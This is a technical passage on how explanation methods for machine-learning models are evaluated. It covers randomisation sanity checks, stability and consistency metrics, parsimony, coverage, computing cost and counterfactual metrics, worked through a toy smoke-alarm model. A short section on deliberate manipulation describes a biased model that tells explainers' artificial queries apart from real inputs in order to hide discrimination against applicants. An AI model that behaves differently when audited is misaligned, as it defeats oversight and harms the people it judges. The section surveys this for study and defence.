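Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with the similarity scores. A method that ignores the model and returns random noise produces an unrelated heatmap every time, so it gets nearly the best possible score. They prove this for SSIM, whose formula includes the covariance between the two heatmaps. Noise brings that covariance close to zero. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

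Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep a large influence on the output. Some networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would misrepresent the model.

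These flaws help explain why randomisation and perturbation tests favour different methods. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse under randomisation. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation tests have their own problems with unnatural inputs, but these tests do use the trained model. They advise using randomisation only to decide whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that pass.

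### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of each image before the comparison, and randomises parameters from the input upwards. Averaging removed much of the noise that had helped gradient methods, and their scores got worse. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, so this noise explains only a small part of the gap.

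Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and checks whether the heatmap becomes more complex:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

To calculate the entropy, the program sorts the attribution values into bins and computes −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of values in each bin. If a heatmap's values are split evenly between two bins, its entropy is 0.69. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy doubles to 1.39 and the score is 1. Random noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it should score about 0.

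A weakness of this repair is that entropy ignores where the values are, so the score would be 0 if the highlighted region moved from the bird to the branches without changing size or intensity. The results were also mixed. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods in the ranking, and no method was best on every task. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, but ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings.

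Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the revised versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error, and the highest score was 0.74 out of 1. The explanations from every method they examined changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, passed the yes-or-no test.

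Passing the test shows that an explanation meets a necessary condition, not that it is right. If a program computed A and then swapped the smoke detectors' number with the heat sensor's, its explanations would respond to the weights just as strongly but would be wrong every time. Some recent papers still claim more than the scores show. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls the test a complementary diagnostic and mentions its known shortcomings, yet presents its new methods' low similarity scores as evidence that those methods depend strongly on the model's actual decision process.

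*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models of the Earth system, uses the test more carefully. It randomises all the weights at once, with five random starts, and compares the trained model's explanations with those of the random models. It also compares the random models' explanations with one another and with the input, as controls for similarity that comes from the input or the network's structure alone. The study uses Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation because most of its attributions are almost zero, and their shared ranks would make unrelated explanations look alike.

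## Stability under small changes and repeated runs

A randomisation test penalises explanations that stay the same when the model changes. Stability metrics penalise explanations that change when nothing important has. Researchers use the words "stability" and "robustness" for at least four such properties:

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The input, slightly | The model |
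| Consistency | Only the random numbers that the explanation method draws | The input and the model |
| Resistance to manipulation | The input or the model, on purpose | Usually the prediction |
| Agreement between models | The model | The input and, roughly, the accuracy |

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses "robustness" for the first property. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) measures "stability" by the second. Dembinsky and colleagues group the first and third under "continuity" and do not require the fourth. Papers on the first property also define it differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one definition that covers all similar inputs and another that covers only small changes to unimportant features.

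A fifth meaning is closer to sufficiency. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of features, and its stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r more features are added. Suppose the alarm rings at an output of 1 or more. With only x1 in the explanation, the alarm rings and adding sensors never stops it, so the rate is 1. With only x3, the alarm is silent, but adding either smoke detector makes it ring. For r = 1, there are three cases (adding nothing, x1 or x2), and the prediction stays the same only when nothing is added, so the rate is 1/3.

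### Measuring continuity

The usual argument for continuity is that people apply an explanation beyond the exact input it came from. If debt explains one refused loan, a reader will expect it to explain a nearly identical application too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure how far this holds with a local Lipschitz estimate:

local Lipschitz estimate = largest value, over inputs x′ within distance ε of x, of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

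Here φ(x) is the list of attributions at x, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line length. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, so a lower value means a more stable explanation. Finding the neighbour that gives the largest value requires a search, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited to 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Some data, such as categories in criminal records, cannot change by small amounts. For such data, they compared each person only with similar people in the test set.

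In one of the paper's examples, an image network labelled a photograph "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308. A barely visible change to the photograph moved the probability to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient heatmap. Across the paper's experiments, methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were less stable than methods that use gradients. The paper gives no threshold for a good stability score, because what is reasonable depends on the application, and uses the score only to compare methods.

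Yeh and colleagues, who also introduced infidelity, leave out the division:

max-sensitivity = largest value, over inputs x′ within distance r of x, of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

This is easier to estimate from random samples, and it stays finite as long as the attributions do. The Lipschitz estimate can grow without limit for the gradients of common neural networks, because two almost identical inputs can lie on different sides of a corner in the function.

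Both scores depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten makes an explanation look ten times less stable. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore uses percentage changes:

relative input stability = largest value, over nearby x′ with the same predicted class, of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

The inner divisions are done feature by feature, and the denominator has a small minimum value so that it never reaches zero. Despite the metric's name, a lower value again means a more stable explanation. Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in the network's internal representation or in its raw output scores. They account for cases where two inputs look alike but the model processes them very differently, so a faithful explanation may have to change.

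### When the model itself jumps

The alarm's sensors have so far been either on or off. To test continuity, suppose instead that they give continuous readings, with the same formula max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3. At (1.01, 1, 1) the first smoke detector has the higher reading, so a small rise in x1 raises the output and a small rise in x2 does nothing. At (1, 1.01, 1) the roles are reversed. The table compares the gradient with Shapley values and occlusion, the methods behind A and B, and with a program that returns the same three numbers for every input:

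| Method | Explanation at (1.01, 1, 1) | Explanation at (1, 1.01, 1) | Movement of explanation / movement of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0.4) | 100 |
| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.51, 0.4) | 1 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0.01, 0.4) | 1 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 0 |

The gradient moves 100 times as far as the input. A point half as far away, just across the line where x1 equals x2, gives a local Lipschitz estimate of 200, and starting closer to the line would raise the estimate further. Max-sensitivity is 1.41 for any radius that reaches across the line and 0 for any smaller one, so the choice of radius determines whether the gradient looks erratic or perfectly stable.

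The gradient is correct at both inputs. It changes because a different detector controls the output at each one, but a continuity metric gives it a worse score for changing. The variant of relative stability that divides by the change in output would score it even worse, because the output is 1.41 at both points.

Relative input stability also differs between Shapley values and occlusion, although their attributions change by the same amount. For this pair, the Shapley values score about 2. Occlusion has no score because x2's attribution starts at 0, and a percentage change from 0 is undefined. A program can replace the zero with a small number, but that number then largely determines the score.

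The constant explanation gets a perfect score on all of these metrics. It would still be (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) if both smoke detectors were silent or if somebody replaced the alarm with a different model. Yeh and colleagues note more generally that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but need not be meaningful. A continuity score is therefore uninformative without a fidelity score.

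They also show that the two properties need not conflict. They prove that if an explanation changes much more sharply than the model's output around an input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. For example, the alarm's gradient at (1.01, 1, 1) is exact for tiny changes, but it predicts that setting x1 to 0 will lower the output by 1.01. The output falls by only 0.01, because x2 then determines it.

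SmoothGrad reduces such jumps by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each sensor reverses which of x1 and x2 is higher in almost half the copies. The average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47, 0.4) at the first input and (0.47, 0.53, 0.4) at the second, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 6. These averages are close to A's values, and they predict the effect of silencing both detectors much better than they predict the effect of silencing one. However, they no longer show that a tiny rise in x2 has no effect at (1.01, 1, 1).

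On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The limit is higher for models with steeper gradients and for smaller noise, so stability comes partly from averaging over a wider area.

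How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies on an object and, in some images, on background noise. An engineer looking for faults needs to see the noise, even if that makes the explanation change abruptly between similar images. Somebody who wants to understand what the classifier has learned about the object needs the parts that stay relevant across similar images, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. In the alarm example, a technician who wants to know which detector currently controls the alarm should use the gradient despite its poor score.

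### Agreement across repeated runs

Consistency matters only for methods that involve chance. The gradient and occlusion give the same result every time, while LIME queries the model on randomly changed copies of the input and can give a different answer on each run. The simplest metric counts how often repeated runs produce identical explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues use a graded version:

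stability = average similarity between the explanation and those from repeated runs on the same input

The score uses Pearson correlation to measure similarity across ten runs and has the same weaknesses as faithfulness correlation. For example, two runs that return (0.52, 0.48, 0.4) and (0.48, 0.52, 0.4) have a correlation of only 0.79, although no value differs by more than 0.04.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines two indices for comparing repeated runs of LIME. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how similar a feature's coefficients are across runs. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher values mean greater stability.

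The original on-off alarm shows how the VSI can be low while the CSI is high. If LIME tries all eight combinations of sensors and weights them equally, its coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the same as A. A random sample of combinations gives slightly different numbers. If LIME is limited to one sensor, the smoke detector it selects varies randomly between runs, so the VSI is low. The selected detector's coefficient stays near 0.5, so the CSI can still be high. The disagreement between runs shows that the detectors are interchangeable, which can't be seen from a single run.

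Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but the choice of detector would be just as arbitrary. More samples reduce the variation, and so can other settings, but settings chosen only for stability may give a poor description of the model. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore searches for the most stable settings that still let the linear surrogate fit the model well near the input.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that an explanation is good overall. Stradiotti and colleagues tried to identify poor explanations of a model that distinguishes sleep from waking. Run-to-run stability alone scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and their combined method scored 0.77. They counted an explanation as good only if it was also faithful and plausible, so a stability score could not have identified every poor explanation.

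### Deliberate manipulation

Tests that make random changes to an input may miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an attacker can substantially change an image's heatmap by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a biased model whose bias LIME and SHAP do not detect. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, so a model that can distinguish these from real inputs can give unbiased outputs on them while discriminating against real applicants.

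Dembinsky and colleagues review later extensions of these attacks. Some change the explanation while keeping the prediction fixed, and others change the prediction while keeping the explanation similar. The second kind could make a wrong prediction look well founded. A method that gives the same explanation for every input resists the first kind completely but always fails against the second. To score a method, researchers limit the size of the perturbation and report either how much the explanation changed or how often the attack succeeded. A good score shows only that the method withstood the attacks they tried.

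Other attacks change the model's weights while keeping its predictions nearly the same. A model's owner could use them to hide a forbidden feature from the explanations or to produce a chosen heatmap. But a changed explanation does not always indicate a flaw in the explanation method. In the twin smoke detector example, replacing x1 + 0.4·x3 with x2 + 0.4·x3 leaves every recorded prediction unchanged, but a faithful explanation has to change, so a metric that rewards unchanged explanations would reward a false one here.

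### Whether equally accurate models should agree

Even without an attacker, developers who train several models on the same data often get equal accuracy from models that rely on different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Classification schemes differ on whether explanations of such models should be similar. DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the online companion to the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, lists four frameworks whose definitions of consistency include this similarity: those of Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, Carvalho and colleagues, Molnar, and Nauta and colleagues.

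One argument for requiring explanations to agree across models is that an explanation shared by many models probably reflects a pattern in the data, while one found in a single model may reflect a quirk of its training. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, so their explanations should sometimes differ. They leave agreement out of their definition of consistency but keep a group of metrics that measure it, which they classify mainly under plausibility. They warn that high agreement does not always indicate good explanations, nor low agreement bad ones.

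Whether explanations agree across equally good models is irrelevant when the question is how one deployed model works. A refused loan applicant needs to know why the lender's model refused them, not how models the lender never used would have decided. Agreement is more useful to a scientist who uses models to learn about a disease, since a feature that matters in only one of 20 equally good models is a poor lead.

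Disagreement can also come from the explanation method. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tried to tell the two causes apart in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks whether outputs are related as expected. For example, shifting a feature with a high attribution should change the prediction more than shifting one with a low attribution.

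They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of wine quality ratings. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME and compared the models in pairs. When two explanations put different features first, each model should respond more to its own top feature than to the other's. The table gives the results of this check and four others:

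| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree on the top feature | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |
| Disagreements that the models' responses do not support | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few to test |
| Pairs that agree on the top feature but respond in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Cases where the top feature does not move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
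| Low-ranked features that still affect the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the top two attributions are out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Most disagreements therefore did not match a difference in how the models responded, and for SHAP the rate of support was close to that for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method. This conclusion may be too strong for SHAP, because the check changes one feature while holding the others fixed. Shapley values can fail this check for the same reason that A mispredicts the failure of a single smoke detector.

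The near-total agreement under LIME is just as hard to interpret. One feature may dominate in all 27 wine models, or LIME may rank the same feature first despite differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open. The models were also fairly similar. All 16 house-price models came from one family, which combines many small decision trees, so the study provides little evidence about how often very different models would disagree.

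## Brevity, coverage and computing cost

Limiting LIME to one sensor made its explanations of the alarm unstable, but developers often set such limits to keep explanations short. Researchers call this brevity parsimony, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed a way to measure an explanation's size. Coverage and efficiency are more practical properties. Coverage is the share of cases for which a method produces an explanation, and efficiency is mainly how long the method takes to produce one.

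### Counting features and measuring concentration

The simplest metric is the number of parts in an explanation, such as features with a non-zero attribution, rules in a rule list, nodes in a decision tree or words in a text. A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has a size of 3 and B = (0, 0, 0.4) a size of 1. Rounding errors that turned B into (0.001, 0.001, 0.4) would raise its size to 3. A program can instead count the features whose share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold, as *DocXEval* (2026) does for models that read documents, but the result depends on the threshold. A's shares are 36%, 36% and 29%, so three features count at a threshold of 25%, two at 30% and none at 40%.

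A count also leaves out how features combine. The formulas x1 + x2 + 0.4·x3 and max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 both use three sensors, but the second is harder to explain. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) describes an alternative that also measures how strongly the features interact.

Bhatt and colleagues avoid the threshold by measuring how evenly an explanation spreads its credit:

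entropy = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the absolute attribution of feature i divided by the sum of all absolute attributions

The entropy ranges from 0, when one feature gets all the credit, to ln n, when all n features get equal credit, and lower is better. For A, the entropy is 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.358 = 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. B scores 0, and its version with rounding errors scores 0.03. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally important features, which is 2.98 for A and 1 for B.

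B gets its perfect score by leaving out both smoke detectors. The formula doesn't involve the model, so an explanation that credited only a fourth, unconnected sensor would also score 0.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is another measure of concentration. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) gives the formula for attributions sorted from smallest to largest:

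Gini index = 1 − 2 × Σ pₖ·(n − k + 0.5)/n

Here pₖ is the share of the k-th smallest attribution, and a higher score means a more concentrated explanation. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.67, the highest possible score with three features.

Both measures depend on the number of features. If the alarm had 97 more sensors, all unconnected and with attributions of 0, A's Gini index would rise to 0.97, although a reader would still have the same three sensors to think about. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) met this problem with pictures of handwritten digits in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. The pictures are mostly black, so even an ordinary network can get a high Gini index. The paper therefore reports improvements over an ordinary network instead of raw scores.

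A's entropy would stay at 1.09, but the maximum possible entropy would rise to 4.61. The 32 datasets that Pereira and colleagues used had between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranged from 1.39 to 7.48. The correlation between entropy and the number of features was 0.71, which makes raw scores from different datasets hard to compare. Dividing by the maximum puts every score between 0 and 1, but the score then measures brevity relative to the number of features in the dataset. An explanation that gives equal credit to five features would score 1 in a dataset with five features and 0.22 in one with 1,776, although its length is the same in both.

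### How many features the prediction needs

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) define a metric called effective complexity in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They hold the top k features at their actual values, let the others vary and measure the average error in the model's output. Effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps this error below a chosen tolerance.

For the alarm, suppose that each sensor free to vary is on half the time, and that the error is the squared distance from the original output of 1.4:

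| Sensors held fixed | Average error with A's ranking | Average error with B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, A has an effective complexity of 1 and B of 2, because one smoke detector determines most of the output and the heat sensor determines little. Entropy ranks A and B in the opposite order. With a tolerance of 0.05, A needs all three sensors and B still needs two. Effective complexity resembles sufficiency, but it counts the features needed to keep the error within a set tolerance instead of measuring the error for a set number of features.

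Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried this on a news excerpt that a network had classified by topic. They kept the words that each method needed and replaced the rest with random words:

| Method | Words with non-zero attributions | Effective complexity | Share of altered texts that kept the predicted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 25 | 17 | 77% |
| Gradient × input | 25 | 13 | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 6 | 76% |

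The plain count does not distinguish the three methods, but integrated gradients preserved the topic about as often with 6 words as the gradient did with 17. Integrated gradients was worse than gradient × input at ranking individual words, as its attributions had a correlation of 0.20 with the uncertainty caused by not knowing each word, compared with 0.35 for gradient × input. A single excerpt is not enough to rank the methods in general.

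### Is a shorter explanation better?

The case for parsimony metrics has three steps:

1. People can keep only a limited amount of information in mind.
2. Shorter explanations are therefore easier to grasp.
3. Explanations that are easier to grasp are better.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the first step to justify scoring explanations by entropy. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) presents the second step as an assumption. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

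The third step fails when a short explanation omits the decisive factor. Suppose again that the alarm rings at an output of 1 or more, so the heat sensor never affects whether it rings. B has the best possible entropy, but someone who asks why the alarm rang and gets B learns only about the heat sensor.

*GANMEX* explains why a network chose one class over a similar one, and it treats a high Gini index as a good sign because only a few details should distinguish such classes. On real images, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scored about as well on this index as the best methods, but the paper suggests that it did so by wrongly hiding key features. If zero stands for black, this method gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, however important the pixel is.

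Parsimony can also conflict with combining explanations. Suppose one explanation credits only x1 and another only x2. Each has an entropy of 0. Their average credits both detectors equally, which shows the redundancy better but raises the entropy to 0.69. Bhatt and colleagues use a similar example to show that averaging can make explanations more complex, and they propose ways of combining explanations that never raise the entropy above that of any original. Here, the combined explanation would have to leave out one of the detectors.

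Developers can shorten explanations without leaving out anything the model uses by training the model to rely on fewer features. Chalasani and colleagues did this with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. They proved that, in single-layer networks, this tends to shrink the weights of weakly relevant features towards zero. On CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. A standard penalty on large weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%.

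### Five pixels and five concepts

The sizes of two explanations can be compared only if they are measured in comparable units. Five pixels and five concepts have the same count, but a viewer can learn almost nothing from five scattered pixels, while five concepts such as "unstable employment" may summarise a whole loan application. A heatmap that marks 2,000 neighbouring pixels may still be easy to read because together they form a single feature, such as a bird's beak.

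For images, some metrics therefore measure how compact the highlighted region is. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one that takes the area of the smallest box around all pixels above a threshold. In the 16-pixel heatmap of the bird, a threshold of 4 leaves two pixels, but the box around them covers six.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that any single metric could compare pixel attributions, attributions for larger patches and explanations by example. They propose scoring the units separately, using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Simple units should reveal little about the details of the original input but a lot about the prediction.

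They tested this with LIME and a model that identified the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten measurements of the writing. Sorting the measurements into ranges cut the information about the input from 8.80 to 0.92, while the information about the prediction fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. When they overwrote three random measurements with a meaningless number, the information about the prediction was 0.51, but in the case they examined, LIME confused evidence for the prediction with evidence against it. The score is an average over many inputs, so it can miss a fault in a single explanation.

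The choice of units can also remove the disagreement between A and B. If x1 and x2 form one unit called "smoke", Shapley values give (1, 0.4), and so does occlusion if it removes both detectors together. The entropy is then 0.60. *DocXEval* also scores groups of features, but it adds up existing attributions. That would turn B into (0, 0.4), so smoke would still have an attribution of 0 and the entropy would still be 0.

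### Coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that have a valid explanation. The criteria for validity depend on the method. LIME, for example, needs enough altered copies of the input on each side of the decision. If a lender refused 1,000 applications and LIME failed on 80, its coverage would be 92%. The 80 failures would tend to be the clearest refusals, because small changes to those applications rarely alter the decision.

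Only two of Dembinsky and colleagues' 41 groups of metrics measure coverage, and one of them counts output classes instead of inputs. Most attribution methods return numbers for any input, so their coverage is automatically 100%. The number of cases a single rule covers is a separate measure that matters for surrogate models.

Coverage is informative when a system can decline to explain some cases. Stradiotti and colleagues built one that withholds both the prediction and the explanation when it predicts that the explanation will be poor, and passes the case to a person. They varied the share of withheld cases from 1% to 25% and reported the percentage of poor explanations among those shown and among those withheld. This shows how much the quality of the explanations users see improves as coverage falls. They suggest setting the share according to how many cases people have time to handle.

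### Computing cost

Efficiency also needs few metrics, because it can be timed directly. Dembinsky and colleagues put all 34 publications on the subject into one group, execution time. Most report the time per explanation on stated hardware, and some also analyse how the number of steps grows with the size of the input.

This growth can matter more than the time for one small example. Occlusion runs the model once on the full input and once for each removed feature. Exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model need a run for every possible group of features. If each run takes a millisecond:

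| Features | Runs for occlusion | Runs for exact Shapley values | Time for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

Sampling avoids this growth. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation for every dataset, which keeps the number of model runs nearly constant. But 200 samples cannot determine 1,776 separate attributions without further assumptions, so accuracy may fall even though the running time stays constant.

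Dembinsky and colleagues also count portability, the range of models a method applies to, as part of efficiency. They found no computed metric for it and treat it as a descriptive property of the method, because it cannot be determined from an individual explanation. Occlusion works with any model that accepts altered inputs, whereas gradient methods need a model with usable gradients, which excludes ordinary decision trees. The percentage of model types a method supports would depend on which types were listed.

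### Reporting the trade-off

A program that returned B for every input would have perfect parsimony, continuity, consistency and coverage, and would take almost no time to run. Only a fidelity test would detect the problem. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore put fidelity first and treat coverage and efficiency as a bonus. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez note that philosophers who discuss simplicity assume the explanation is true, which nobody can take for granted in machine learning.

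One way to report the trade-off is to shorten an explanation step by step and give its fidelity at each length. The table does this for A and adds two rivals. Infidelity is the average squared error over all seven ways of silencing one or more of the three real sensors, with equal weight for each, and lower is better:

| Explanation | Features credited | Entropy | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.09 | 0.143 |
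| A without the heat sensor | 2 | 0.69 | 0.120 |
| A with x1 only | 1 | 0 | 0.234 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.286 |
| An unconnected sensor only | 1 | 0 | 0.491 |

Three explanations have perfect entropy, but their infidelity differs by a factor of two. A reader can discard any explanation if another is at least as brief and more faithful. That leaves A without the heat sensor and A with x1 only, and the choice between them depends on how much error the user will accept for a shorter explanation. Removing the heat sensor from A improves its score because A overestimates the loss when a smoke detector and the heat sensor fail together. The report must also state which removals were used, because B would score better than every other explanation in the table if only single failures counted.

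Pereira and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on real data. For their most accurate models, on cases that all the models got wrong, the average entropy was 2.57 for feature ablation, 4.97 for LIME and 5.22 for their version of Shapley values. These scores correspond to roughly 13, 144 and 185 equally important features, so ablation gave much shorter explanations. Its explanations were not measurably less faithful on selectivity, the fidelity score that does not favour ablation by construction, where the three methods scored 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31.

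## Metrics for counterfactuals, surrogate models and concepts

Entropy and deletion curves require a number for each feature. Counterfactuals, decision trees and concepts do not include these numbers, so researchers measure the same properties with other formulas. They have fewer of these to choose from. Of Dembinsky and colleagues' 41 groups of metrics, 25 apply to feature attributions, but published work had used only 15 for example-based explanations such as counterfactuals, 11 for surrogate models and 6 for concepts.

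### Two counterfactuals for one refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses an application but would have approved either of two changed versions, C and D:

| Feature | Refused application | C | D | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | €12,000 | €8,000 | €11,000 | €2,000 |
| Income | €30,000 | €30,000 | €35,000 | €10,000 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Age | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

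The typical spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD): take each applicant's distance from the median value, then take the median of those distances. Researchers usually score counterfactuals on six properties:

| Property | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Counterfactuals that get the desired prediction / inputs to explain | Higher |
| Proximity | Distance between the input and the counterfactual | Lower |
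| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Lower |
| Closeness to the data | Average distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest training examples | Lower |
| Diversity | Average distance between all pairs of counterfactuals for the same input | Higher |
| Actionability | Counterfactuals that satisfy every constraint / all counterfactuals | Higher |

Four of the six depend on how one measures distance or which changes one allows. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, suggests this distance as a first choice:

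distance(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the input, x′ is the counterfactual, and the sum runs over the features. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely among applicants. C changes the debt by €4,000, which is twice the MAD for debt, so its distance is 2.0. D changes three features by half their MAD each, so its distance is 1.5. D is therefore better on proximity, and C is better on sparsity because it changes one feature instead of three. An applicant who could sell a car to pay off debt would probably prefer C despite its larger distance.

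The proximity ranking also depends on how distance is calculated. Without the division, C moves by 4,000 and D by 6,001, so C is closer, and the extra year in the job counts the same as one euro. If D's three changes were 0.8 spreads each, their sum would be 2.4, making C closer, but their straight-line distance would be 1.39, making D closer.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives an example from a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. The model predicted an above-average result for a student with a college average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. The search looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction average. With an ordinary squared distance, it lowered the exam score only slightly, to 45.9, but lowered the college average to −1.6, which is impossible. When the distance accounted for each feature's spread, the search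 returned a college average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

Measuring closeness to the data is meant to catch impossible cases like the first one. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses the average distance from the counterfactual to the five nearest training examples. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, instead fits a separate model of how the data are distributed and reports how likely the counterfactual is under that model.

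Diversity applies when a method offers several counterfactuals. C and D differ by 1.5 spreads in debt, 0.5 in income and 0.5 in years of employment, so their diversity is 2.5.

Measuring actionability requires someone to specify the constraints. *FCx* (2026) reports the percentage of counterfactuals that satisfy a set of logical rules, some about one feature and some about two. Counterfactual D leaves the applicant's age unchanged, so it passes the one-feature rule that age must not change. But it also requires another year in the job, and by then the applicant will be 41. Only a rule that links age to time in the job would catch this.

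When the search restricted race to the two values in the law school data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white. These changes are useless as advice, but they are evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. A method that kept race fixed would score better on actionability but would hide that dependence.

### Comparing counterfactual methods

Published scores are hard to compare because papers use the same name for different metrics. *FlowCF* (2026) defines sparsity as the fraction of features changed, so lower is better. One of the two evaluation protocols in *CounterFlowNet* (2026) defines it as the fraction left unchanged, so higher is better. C would score 0.25 under the first definition and 0.75 under the second. *ACE* (2025) defines sparsity as a sum of absolute changes, which most papers would call proximity, and by that definition D could count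 as sparser than C. Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" to mean how independent the changed features within a single counterfactual are of one another.

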